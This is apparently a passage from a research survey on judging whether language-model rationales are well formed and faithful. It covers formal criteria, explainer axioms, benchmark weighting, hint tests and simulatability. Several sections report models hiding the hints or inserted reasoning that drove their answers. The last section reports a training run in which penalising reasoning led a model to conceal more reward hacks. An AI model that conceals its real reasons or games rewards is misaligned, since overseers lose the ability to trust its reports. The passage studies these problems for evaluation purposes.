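The experts agreed almost perfectly on the citations, so the links were not inherently ambiguous, though links in other material can be. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), annotators agreed at 0.80 on which sentences in scientific papers make a claim, but only at 0.46 on the relation the claim asserts. This is only indirect evidence about links between propositions, because those relations hold between things a claim mentions, such as a method and a task.

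Extracting the graph several times and reporting how often each verdict changes is a sensible precaution, but it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) compares the structure that models found in written prompts with the correct structure. About one in five of the parts that models labelled as copied from the prompt file matched nothing marked there, and the models with the most stable output were not always the most accurate.

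### Which criteria can fail alone

Suppose now that the graph is correct. It is still worth knowing whether the criteria measure different things. Consider the claim that Ravi is older than Mei, with the reasons that Ravi was born in 1990 (a) and Mei in 1995 (b). Each reason has an arrow to the verdict ŷ. This rationale passes all five criteria, but small changes make it fail:

| Change | Criteria that fail |
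|---|---|
| Add "Ravi is ten years older than Mei", with arrows from a and b and an arrow to ŷ | Coherence |
| Add "Mei is younger than Ravi", with an arrow from ŷ and another back to ŷ | Non-circularity |
| Send the arrows from a and b to "Ravi is about five years older than Mei" instead, and draw an arrow from there to ŷ | Strong relevance |
| Add "Ravi turned 18 in 2008", with an arrow from a but none to ŷ | Strong and weak relevance |
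| Add "Ravi could already walk when Mei was born", with an arrow to ŷ | Non-redundancy |

Weak relevance is the only criterion that can't fail alone, because strong relevance always fails with it. If an evaluator drops strong relevance, which is usually wise, each of the remaining four criteria can fail while the others hold, so all four are needed.

The criteria still tend to fail together. A circular rationale often fails non-redundancy too, because if every reason rests on another statement in the rationale, no starting premises are left to justify the verdict. The circular rationale about a supplement and memory fails this way once the evaluator merges the statements that paraphrase each other.

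Non-redundancy and weak relevance are also closely connected. Assume that a starting premise with no path to the verdict can't affect sufficiency, so that removing it never turns sufficient premises into insufficient ones. Then every starting premise in a non-redundant explanation has a path to the verdict:

1. The explanation is non-redundant, so its starting premises are sufficient and all of them are needed.
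2. Suppose that one of them, p, has no path to the verdict.
3. By the assumption, the others are sufficient without p.
4. So p isn't needed, which contradicts step 1.

The assumption fails for the auditor's approval, which was necessary even though the evaluator had drawn no arrow from it. Without the date, that version of the footbridge rationale would pass non-redundancy but fail weak relevance. If a starting premise is necessary but has no path to the conclusion, the graph may be missing an arrow.

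Even when the assumption holds, non-redundancy doesn't guarantee weak relevance for the whole explanation. The test covers only starting premises, so it doesn't check "Ravi turned 18 in 2008", which follows from his year of birth and supports no later step. Testing every proposition would guarantee weak relevance throughout, but then most rationales with an intermediate step would fail.

### A proved conflict between similar axioms

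The rationale about Ravi and Mei is both coherent and non-redundant, so these criteria are compatible. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, nevertheless prove a conflict between properties with similar names. They study explainers, which are functions that explain a classifier's decisions using a sample of classified cases. An explanation is a set of feature values, such as "gives milk". Five of their ten axioms matter here:

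- Feasibility: an explanation contains only features of the case it explains.
- Success: every case has at least one explanation.
- Irreducibility: without any one of its features, the explanation would also fit a case in the sample with a different label.
- Completeness: the explainer gives every set of the case's features that fits no differently labelled case in the sample.
- Coherence: if two cases have different labels, no possible case fits an explanation of each.

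According to their theorem, no explainer can satisfy all the axioms in either of these sets:

```
{Feasibility, Success, Coherence, Irreducibility}
{Feasibility, Coherence, Completeness}
```

The theorem lists three more incompatible sets, but they don't include coherence.

A sample of three animals is enough to show the conflict. The last column lists every explanation that satisfies feasibility and irreducibility and that fits no animal with a different label.

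| Animal | Label | Milk | Feathers | Fins | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antelope | Mammal | Yes | No | No | "milk", or "no feathers, no fins" |
| Crow | Bird | No | Yes | No | "feathers", or "no milk, no fins" |
| Trout | Fish | No | No | Yes | "fins", or "no milk, no feathers" |

Suppose the explainer chooses "milk" for the antelope. It can't choose "feathers" for the crow, because an animal with milk and feathers would fit both explanations. It has to choose "no milk, no fins" instead, and by the same reasoning "no milk, no feathers" for the trout. But an animal with none of the three features would fit both of those explanations.

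If the explainer instead chooses "no feathers, no fins" for the antelope, it cannot use the longer explanations for the crow and the trout, because an animal with none of the features would fit all three. That leaves "feathers" and "fins", which clash because an animal could have both. So every choice breaks coherence. Requiring completeness makes the problem worse, since the explainer would have to give all six explanations at once.

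Longer explanations avoid the clash but may be useless. On a dataset of 101 zoo animals, Amgoud and colleagues tried a method that guarantees coherence, and its explanation of why an antelope is a mammal listed 14 of the 16 features. Coherence conflicts with minimality because the explainer sees only a sample of the possible cases. An explainer that considers all of them can give minimal, coherent explanations, but this takes far too long for most classifiers.

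Kotonya and Toni apply coherence within a single rationale, while Amgoud and colleagues apply it between explanations of different cases. Each explanation in Amgoud and colleagues' work lists features of one real case, so it can't contradict itself, and the theorem gives no reason to think that a short rationale is more likely to contradict itself.

The theorem describes a problem that could arise across many fact-checks. Suppose one rationale supports a claim because a government office published the figure it cites, and another refutes a different claim because nobody has confirmed the figure that one cites. Each rationale may seem fine alone, but if both state general rules, a claim citing an unconfirmed government figure would be both supported and refuted. An evaluator can find this contradiction only by comparing rationales.

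### Combining the scores

People who compare models often want one number instead of five. A 2026 technical report from the company Thomson Reuters shows how that can work in practice. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, scored long research reports by language models on law, tax and journalism. The overall score is a weighted average of four measures:

| Measure | What it assesses | Approximate weight |
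|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether the report covers the points that a good answer needs | 40% |
| Factuality | Whether the cited sources support its claims | 35% |
| Relevance | Whether it addresses the topic of the question | 20% |
| Coherence | Whether its claims contradict each other | 5% |

Only coherence closely matches one of Kotonya and Toni's criteria, but the method compares claims in pairs, so it can miss a conflict among three, and it skips pairs whose wording isn't similar enough. Relevance has the same name as their criterion but doesn't involve links. Completeness is closer to sufficiency. The nearest equivalent of non-redundancy is conciseness, which experts criticised in every model. Chen, Parker and colleagues left conciseness out of the total because they considered it too subjective and context-dependent.

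The weights are based on how often experts said each measure mattered most to their impression of a report, using 72 reports by four models. Experts often chose the measure on which the report had its most serious flaws. Coherence therefore has a low weight at least partly because contradictions were rare. All 12 models in the main results scored between 0.97 and 1.00 for coherence in every field. With models that contradicted themselves more often, the same procedure would probably have given coherence a higher weight.

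Other evaluations use different weighting methods. *CompareDR* (2026) uses fixed weights of 30% each for responsiveness and evidence, 20% for readability, and 10% each for reasoning and synthesis. The weights in *DeepSurvey* (2026) reflect its makers' view of a good survey. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) describes a scheme in which a language model sets new weights for each task.

The weight given to each criterion can decide which model ranks first. For journalism, GPT-5.4 scored 0.93 for factuality and 0.37 for completeness, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.66 and 0.65. Sonnet 5 had the higher overall score, 74.1 to 66.3. If factuality counted for 50% and completeness for 25%, GPT-5.4 would lead by about 76 to 74.

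Any weighted average also lets strength in one respect make up for weakness in another. With the *Thomson* weights, dropping from perfect coherence to none lowers the score by 5 points, the same as losing an eighth of the marks for completeness. That may be acceptable for a long report in which one contradiction affects a minor detail, but it is a poor rule for a four-sentence rationale, where a contradiction can invalidate the whole justification. For short rationales, it is better to make coherence and non-circularity requirements and grade only the other criteria.

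Adding up weighted scores makes most sense when the scores measure separate things. An unused premise with no arrows lowers the scores for strong relevance, weak relevance and non-redundancy, so an average of the five criteria would penalise the same sentence three times.

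## Whether a well-formed rationale is true of the model

The scores for the footbridge rationale would be the same whichever model wrote it and however that model reached its verdict. For this reason, the criteria can't show that a rationale is faithful:

1. Whether a rationale meets the criteria depends only on its propositions, its links, the input and the prediction.
2. Two models can give the same prediction for the same input for different reasons, so one rationale can be true of the first model and false of the second.
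3. By step 1, that rationale gets the same scores for both models.
4. So meeting all the criteria doesn't guarantee that a rationale is faithful.

In *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, a thesis on models that explain their answers about images, Ambsdorf (2022) points out that an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct but still unfaithful, if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way.

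### Where the model enters the definitions

Step 1 is clearly true of coherence, non-circularity and both kinds of relevance, because their definitions mention only propositions, links and the prediction. It is also true of non-redundancy, even though the printed definition depends on whether the shortened text is still an explanation for ŷ "by m". A reader can apply either Kotonya and Toni's printed test or the corrected one in its logical sense without running the model or looking inside it.

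One of their properties for argumentative explanations does depend on the model's confidence. They call an explanation "dialectically faithful" if the balance of its arguments matches that confidence. When confidence is at its highest, no argument may contradict the conclusion of an argument for the prediction. When it is high but not at its highest, the arguments for the prediction must be stronger than those attacking them. When it is low, the case for the prediction must be weak or outweighed.

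This is a useful check on overstatement, but it doesn't test faithfulness in the usual sense. Two models can be equally confident for different reasons, so the argument still works if we add confidence to the list in step 1.

A better challenge to step 1 gives the links another meaning. Kotonya and Toni leave R open, so an arrow from p to q could mean that p caused the model to accept q. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets requirements of this kind, including causal relevance between steps and a conclusion that causally depends on them. With such arrows, the graph would describe the model, and a path from a statement to the verdict would show that the statement had mattered to the verdict. But an evaluator can't read causal arrows off the text. Drawing them takes experiments on the model, and the experiments themselves would establish faithfulness.

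### Three models with one rationale

For step 2, imagine three models that check claims about public spending:

- Model A compares the budget with the cost.
- Model B supports every claim that a public project went over budget, because nearly all such claims in its training data were true.
- Model C supports such a claim whenever the evidence mentions two sums of money.

All three models support the claim about the footbridge and print the same rationale, which cites the budget of £2 million and the cost of £2.6 million. The rationale is true only of model A. The table shows what each model returns when an evaluator provides only the rationale's starting premises as evidence and then changes them.

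| Evidence | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Budget removed | Insufficient | Supported | Insufficient |
| Cost removed | Insufficient | Supported | Insufficient |
| Cost changed to £1.8 million | Refuted | Supported | Supported |

The first row tests sufficiency in the model sense, and all three models pass. The next two rows test non-redundancy in the same sense. Model B fails because it returns the same verdict when either premise is removed. Step 1 therefore does not apply to a check that runs the model, and such a check can expose some false rationales. But model C passes both tests, and only the last row, which changes a figure and keeps both sentences, distinguishes it from model A.

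No finite number of tests could establish why model A gives its answers, because another possible model could give the same answers on all of them for a different reason, such as having memorised them. Each test can still rule out particular explanations, so the evaluator should think of likely shortcuts and choose inputs on which they would give a different answer.

Two models that agree on every possible input can still differ in how they work. One might subtract the budget from the cost, while the other only checks which is larger. The rationale's statement that the bridge cost £600,000 more would then describe a step that only the first model took. This difference matters to someone looking for the source of an arithmetical error, though not to someone who only wants to predict verdicts.

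Running the model on altered inputs can also mislead, since the model may change its verdict because of the gap in the text rather than the information removed. Ambsdorf describes one remedy, called remove-and-retrain, which trains a new model on inputs with the same parts missing. The new model is used to the gaps, but the result describes that model, which may have learned to use information that the original ignored.

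Replacing information instead of deleting it can produce cases that make no sense. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied an earlier editing method to the records of breast cancer patients, and the edited records were medically inconsistent. A model's response to such records is poor evidence of how it treats real patients.

### Faithful rationales that fail the criteria

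A faithful rationale can also break the criteria. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a model that wrongly calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 instead of 13, then uses 13 to find the perimeter without mentioning the change. The text is incoherent because the hypotenuse can't have both lengths, and it is also unfaithful in one respect because it leaves out the correction.

Changing 16 to 13 would make this text coherent but would remove the only visible sign that something had gone wrong. Adding "the first calculation gave 16, but the model then used 13" would make the text more faithful. The added sentence is consistent with the rest if we read the whole text as a report on the model's processing, but it gives no reason to believe anything about the triangle, so it adds nothing to the text as a justification.

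The other criteria can also reject an accurate report:

- Non-redundancy. Suppose a model accepts that a museum was closed on Tuesday if the evidence mentions either repairs or a public holiday, and it finds both. A faithful rationale gives both reasons, and fails because either would be enough. Leaving out the holiday makes it minimal but misleading, since a reader would expect the verdict to change if there had been no repairs.
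- Weak relevance. A model may try two methods, abandon the first and answer with the second. A full account includes the abandoned attempt, which has no path to the answer.
- Sufficiency. Model B's honest rationale would be that claims of overspending are usually true. This doesn't entail that the footbridge went over budget.

So the criteria are neither sufficient nor necessary for faithfulness. They are more plausible as requirements for a good justification. A publisher can reasonably send back a rationale that contradicts itself, whatever the cause, but an auditor should keep it because the contradiction may accurately reflect muddled processing. Excluding badly formed rationales from an audit will discard some of the best evidence.

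### What an unfaithful rationale is good for

Kotonya and Toni have a fair reply to these objections. They assume that the users of their framework are people, and they want rationales that justify a prediction to those people. They also distinguish their own properties, which concern form, from properties such as faithfulness, which concern the relation between an explanation and a prediction. Their properties are criteria for justifications, so not measuring faithfulness doesn't make them defective.

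The paper is not entirely consistent about its aim. Its introduction says it focuses on evaluating faithfulness, and its ethics statement links explanations and ways of assessing them to greater model transparency and accountability. Its definitions support the narrower aim but not these broader ones.

The narrower aim is worthwhile. Suppose model B wrote the footbridge rationale. A reader can look up the council's budget and the audited accounts, and do the subtraction. If the figures are right and nothing is missing, the claim is true, however model B came to support it. Similarly, a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it.

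The reader has to check for missing evidence as well as false statements. If the council had added another £1 million to the budget in 2024, the claim would be false, but both figures in the rationale would still be correct. The four statements about the bridge would still be linked in the same way, and a reader who looked up only the cited figures would probably accept the verdict.

An auditor deciding whether the model is fit to use on other claims needs to know whether the rationale is true of the model. The rationale falsely suggests that model B would change its verdict if the bridge had cost £1.8 million. A reader who sees twenty such rationales, finds them all correct and stops checking will trust model B for a skill it lacks. Kotonya and Toni count rationales' ability to help gain users' trust as an advantage, but it is an advantage only if the model deserves that trust. Ambsdorf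 considers persuasive but unfaithful explanations especially dangerous in law and medical diagnosis, where people need to understand the decision accurately.

### Tests with planted hints

Researchers can't observe a model's true reasons directly, so many add a known influence to the prompt and check whether the rationale mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, but the written reasoning didn't mention the bias. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) extended the method to models that write a long chain of thought before answering. When hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

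Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger version on 12 open-weight models, which are models that anyone can download. It used 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the answer in the hint.
4. Judge whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

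Some hints appealed to authority ("a Stanford professor" favoured the suggested answer) or to consistency (the model had supposedly chosen it before). Others presented the suggested answer as metadata, as what an automatic grader expected, or as the result of unauthorised access to the answer key. Together these five hints changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases.

Young judged the reasoning in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. The other method first searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and sent only the cases without a match to a panel of three models. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method found an acknowledgement of the hint.

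| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| Authority | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| Grader | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Unauthorised access | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| All five | 69.7 | 82.6 |

On the first measure, the models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained very little of the difference.

The disagreement over authority matters most for rationales. A model's reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified it as relying on the professor only about half the time. A rationale can name a cause and still deny its influence, for example by reporting the professor's opinion and then arguing for the same answer on other grounds. The choice of judge can also change a model's rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the phrase search but seventh by Claude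 Sonnet 4's classifications.

Absolute figures are hard to compare between studies for the same reason. Young found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and changes to the model could all have contributed.

A reader of a fact-check usually sees only the final text, where the hint appeared much less often. With a simple keyword search, Young found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that models acknowledged the hint only in their reasoning in 55.4% of cases.

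Young takes the gap as a sign that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. That may be too strong, because the models were instructed to select one answer, and a short answer may omit the hint only because it omits nearly everything. The gap is still a good reason to test the text that readers will see as well as the reasoning behind it.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a related method, which inserts text into a model's reasoning. The text told the model to leave an expected item out of its answer and gave a justification. One version avoided Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name, and another because the writer hated humans. The models followed the inserted reasoning in their answers but did not disclose it.

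Hint tests have two limitations. A model's admission that it followed a hint is weak evidence about its reasons on ordinary questions. The tests also need models whose answers change when they are given a hint. Mayne and colleagues argue that this weakness is becoming less common as models improve, which would leave the tests with less to measure. In Young's study, though, hints still changed the answer in between 20% and 45% of runs, depending on the model.

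### Predicting a model's behaviour from its rationale

An evaluator can also change the input and check whether the model behaves as its rationale implies. Mayne and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a vehicle will kill four men if it goes straight on and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on. Its rationale was that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men.

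The rationale appears well formed, since its two reasons are consistent and non-circular, and they support the choice only when taken together. Yet they apply just as well to the swapped case, where GPT-5.2 did the opposite. One pair of answers could differ by chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

Researchers measure this on a larger scale by testing whether a rationale helps an observer predict what the model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, the observer predicts the model's answer to the original input, so a rationale that reveals the answer does very well. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees the original answer and predicts the model's response to a changed input, so a rationale that repeats the original answer helps much less.

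Mayne and colleagues used the second version. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The paired cases were real records that differed in at most two features, which avoids impossible patients. Five language models acted as observers and predicted each answer with and without the rationale. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the rationale delivers:

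```
NSG = (accuracy with rationale − accuracy without)
      / (1 − accuracy without)
```

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If observers are right 70% of the time without the rationales and 79% with them, NSG = 0.09/0.30 = 30%. A negative score means the rationales mislead observers.

Rationales helped for all 18 models tested, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. They helped least on moral dilemmas (6.0%) and most on diabetes (42.8%). Part of the shortfall arises because models can give different answers to the same question, which no rationale could predict. After allowing for this, the highest possible score for Qwen3-32B was 77.8%, but it reached only 35.6%.

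Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of rationales led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In the income task, this happened more often when education or occupation was changed, while changing race, sex or age made no difference. Mayne and colleagues therefore suspect that the models were more likely struggling to describe how they used the most relevant facts than hiding a social bias.

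Any sensible explanation might help an observer, so a good score doesn't by itself show that the rationale describes this particular model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each rationale with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. This closely resembles the situation in step 2 of the argument. The last column of the table gives the second score as a share of the first.

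| Model family | NSG with own rationale | NSG with another model's | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

A model's own rationales were better in every family, by more than chance would explain. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. This is the best evidence here that rationales contain something true of the model that wrote them. But around nine tenths of the benefit remained when the rationales were swapped. Different models may decide such cases for similar reasons, so that one model's rationale is roughly true of another, or most of the benefit may come from telling observers how a reasonable model would decide. The experiment can't distinguish between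 these explanations.

The positive result may not extend to other tasks. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both people and language models as observers, and Mayne and colleagues count their findings as positive too. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), however, studied more open-ended explanations and found that those of two Qwen models did not help observers. After further training, the models' explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, and these were often wrong. The researchers think their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because of the choice of tasks.

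### Training on the criteria

A model trained with the formal criteria as a reward can earn that reward by changing what it writes without changing how it decides. This is a risk for developers, who might reasonably use the criteria this way to teach models to write better rationales.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without properly doing the task) was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Talk of reward hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

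*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about the run, which was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during training, so the model was probably taking more shortcuts while mentioning them less. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This is only one small run with one comparison, but it shows that a reward on the text can make the text less informative while the behaviour gets worse.

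Rewarding coherence, non-circularity, relevance and non-redundancy could have a similar effect, though this is an inference from this run and Google did not test it. Model B, for example, can honestly write that claims of overspending are usually true, or it can write the well-formed rationale about the budget and the accounts. Its verdict is "supported" in both cases, but only the second rationale passes the four tests. Training would therefore teach model B to write the second rationale without pushing it to start comparing the figures.

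Rewarding a model for meeting each criterion could remove a different kind of evidence. A reward for coherence would favour the version of the triangle solution that gives 13 throughout. A reward for weak relevance would discourage a model from reporting its abandoned attempts, and a reward for non-redundancy would discourage it from reporting a second cause. A model that learned to avoid visibly circular reasoning might give no sign that it was stuck. An auditor would learn less from the resulting rationales, even though they would score better on every formal measure.

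The effect might be weaker than in Google's run, which penalized shortcuts directly, because the formal criteria don't forbid a model from mentioning a shortcut. Some rewards would also improve the model's actual reasoning, since a model that writes consistent steps may be more likely to reach the right answer on difficult problems.

A sensible precaution is to apply the criteria only to a rationale that the model writes for readers after it has answered, not to its earlier reasoning. Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and gives the accidental run as an example of why. The precaution protects the reasoning from direct pressure, but it doesn't make the rationale faithful.

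Mayne and colleagues suggest rewarding predictive value instead. This reward depends on what the model does with changed inputs, so step 1 of the argument doesn't apply to it. It would expose model B, whose rationale predicts a change of verdict that doesn't happen. The results of *Would this change your answer?* are a warning that training can also produce confident, specific explanations that are often wrong and mislead even strong observers. A developer who tries this reward should use strong observers and keep some faithfulness tests, such as planted hints, entirely out of training.
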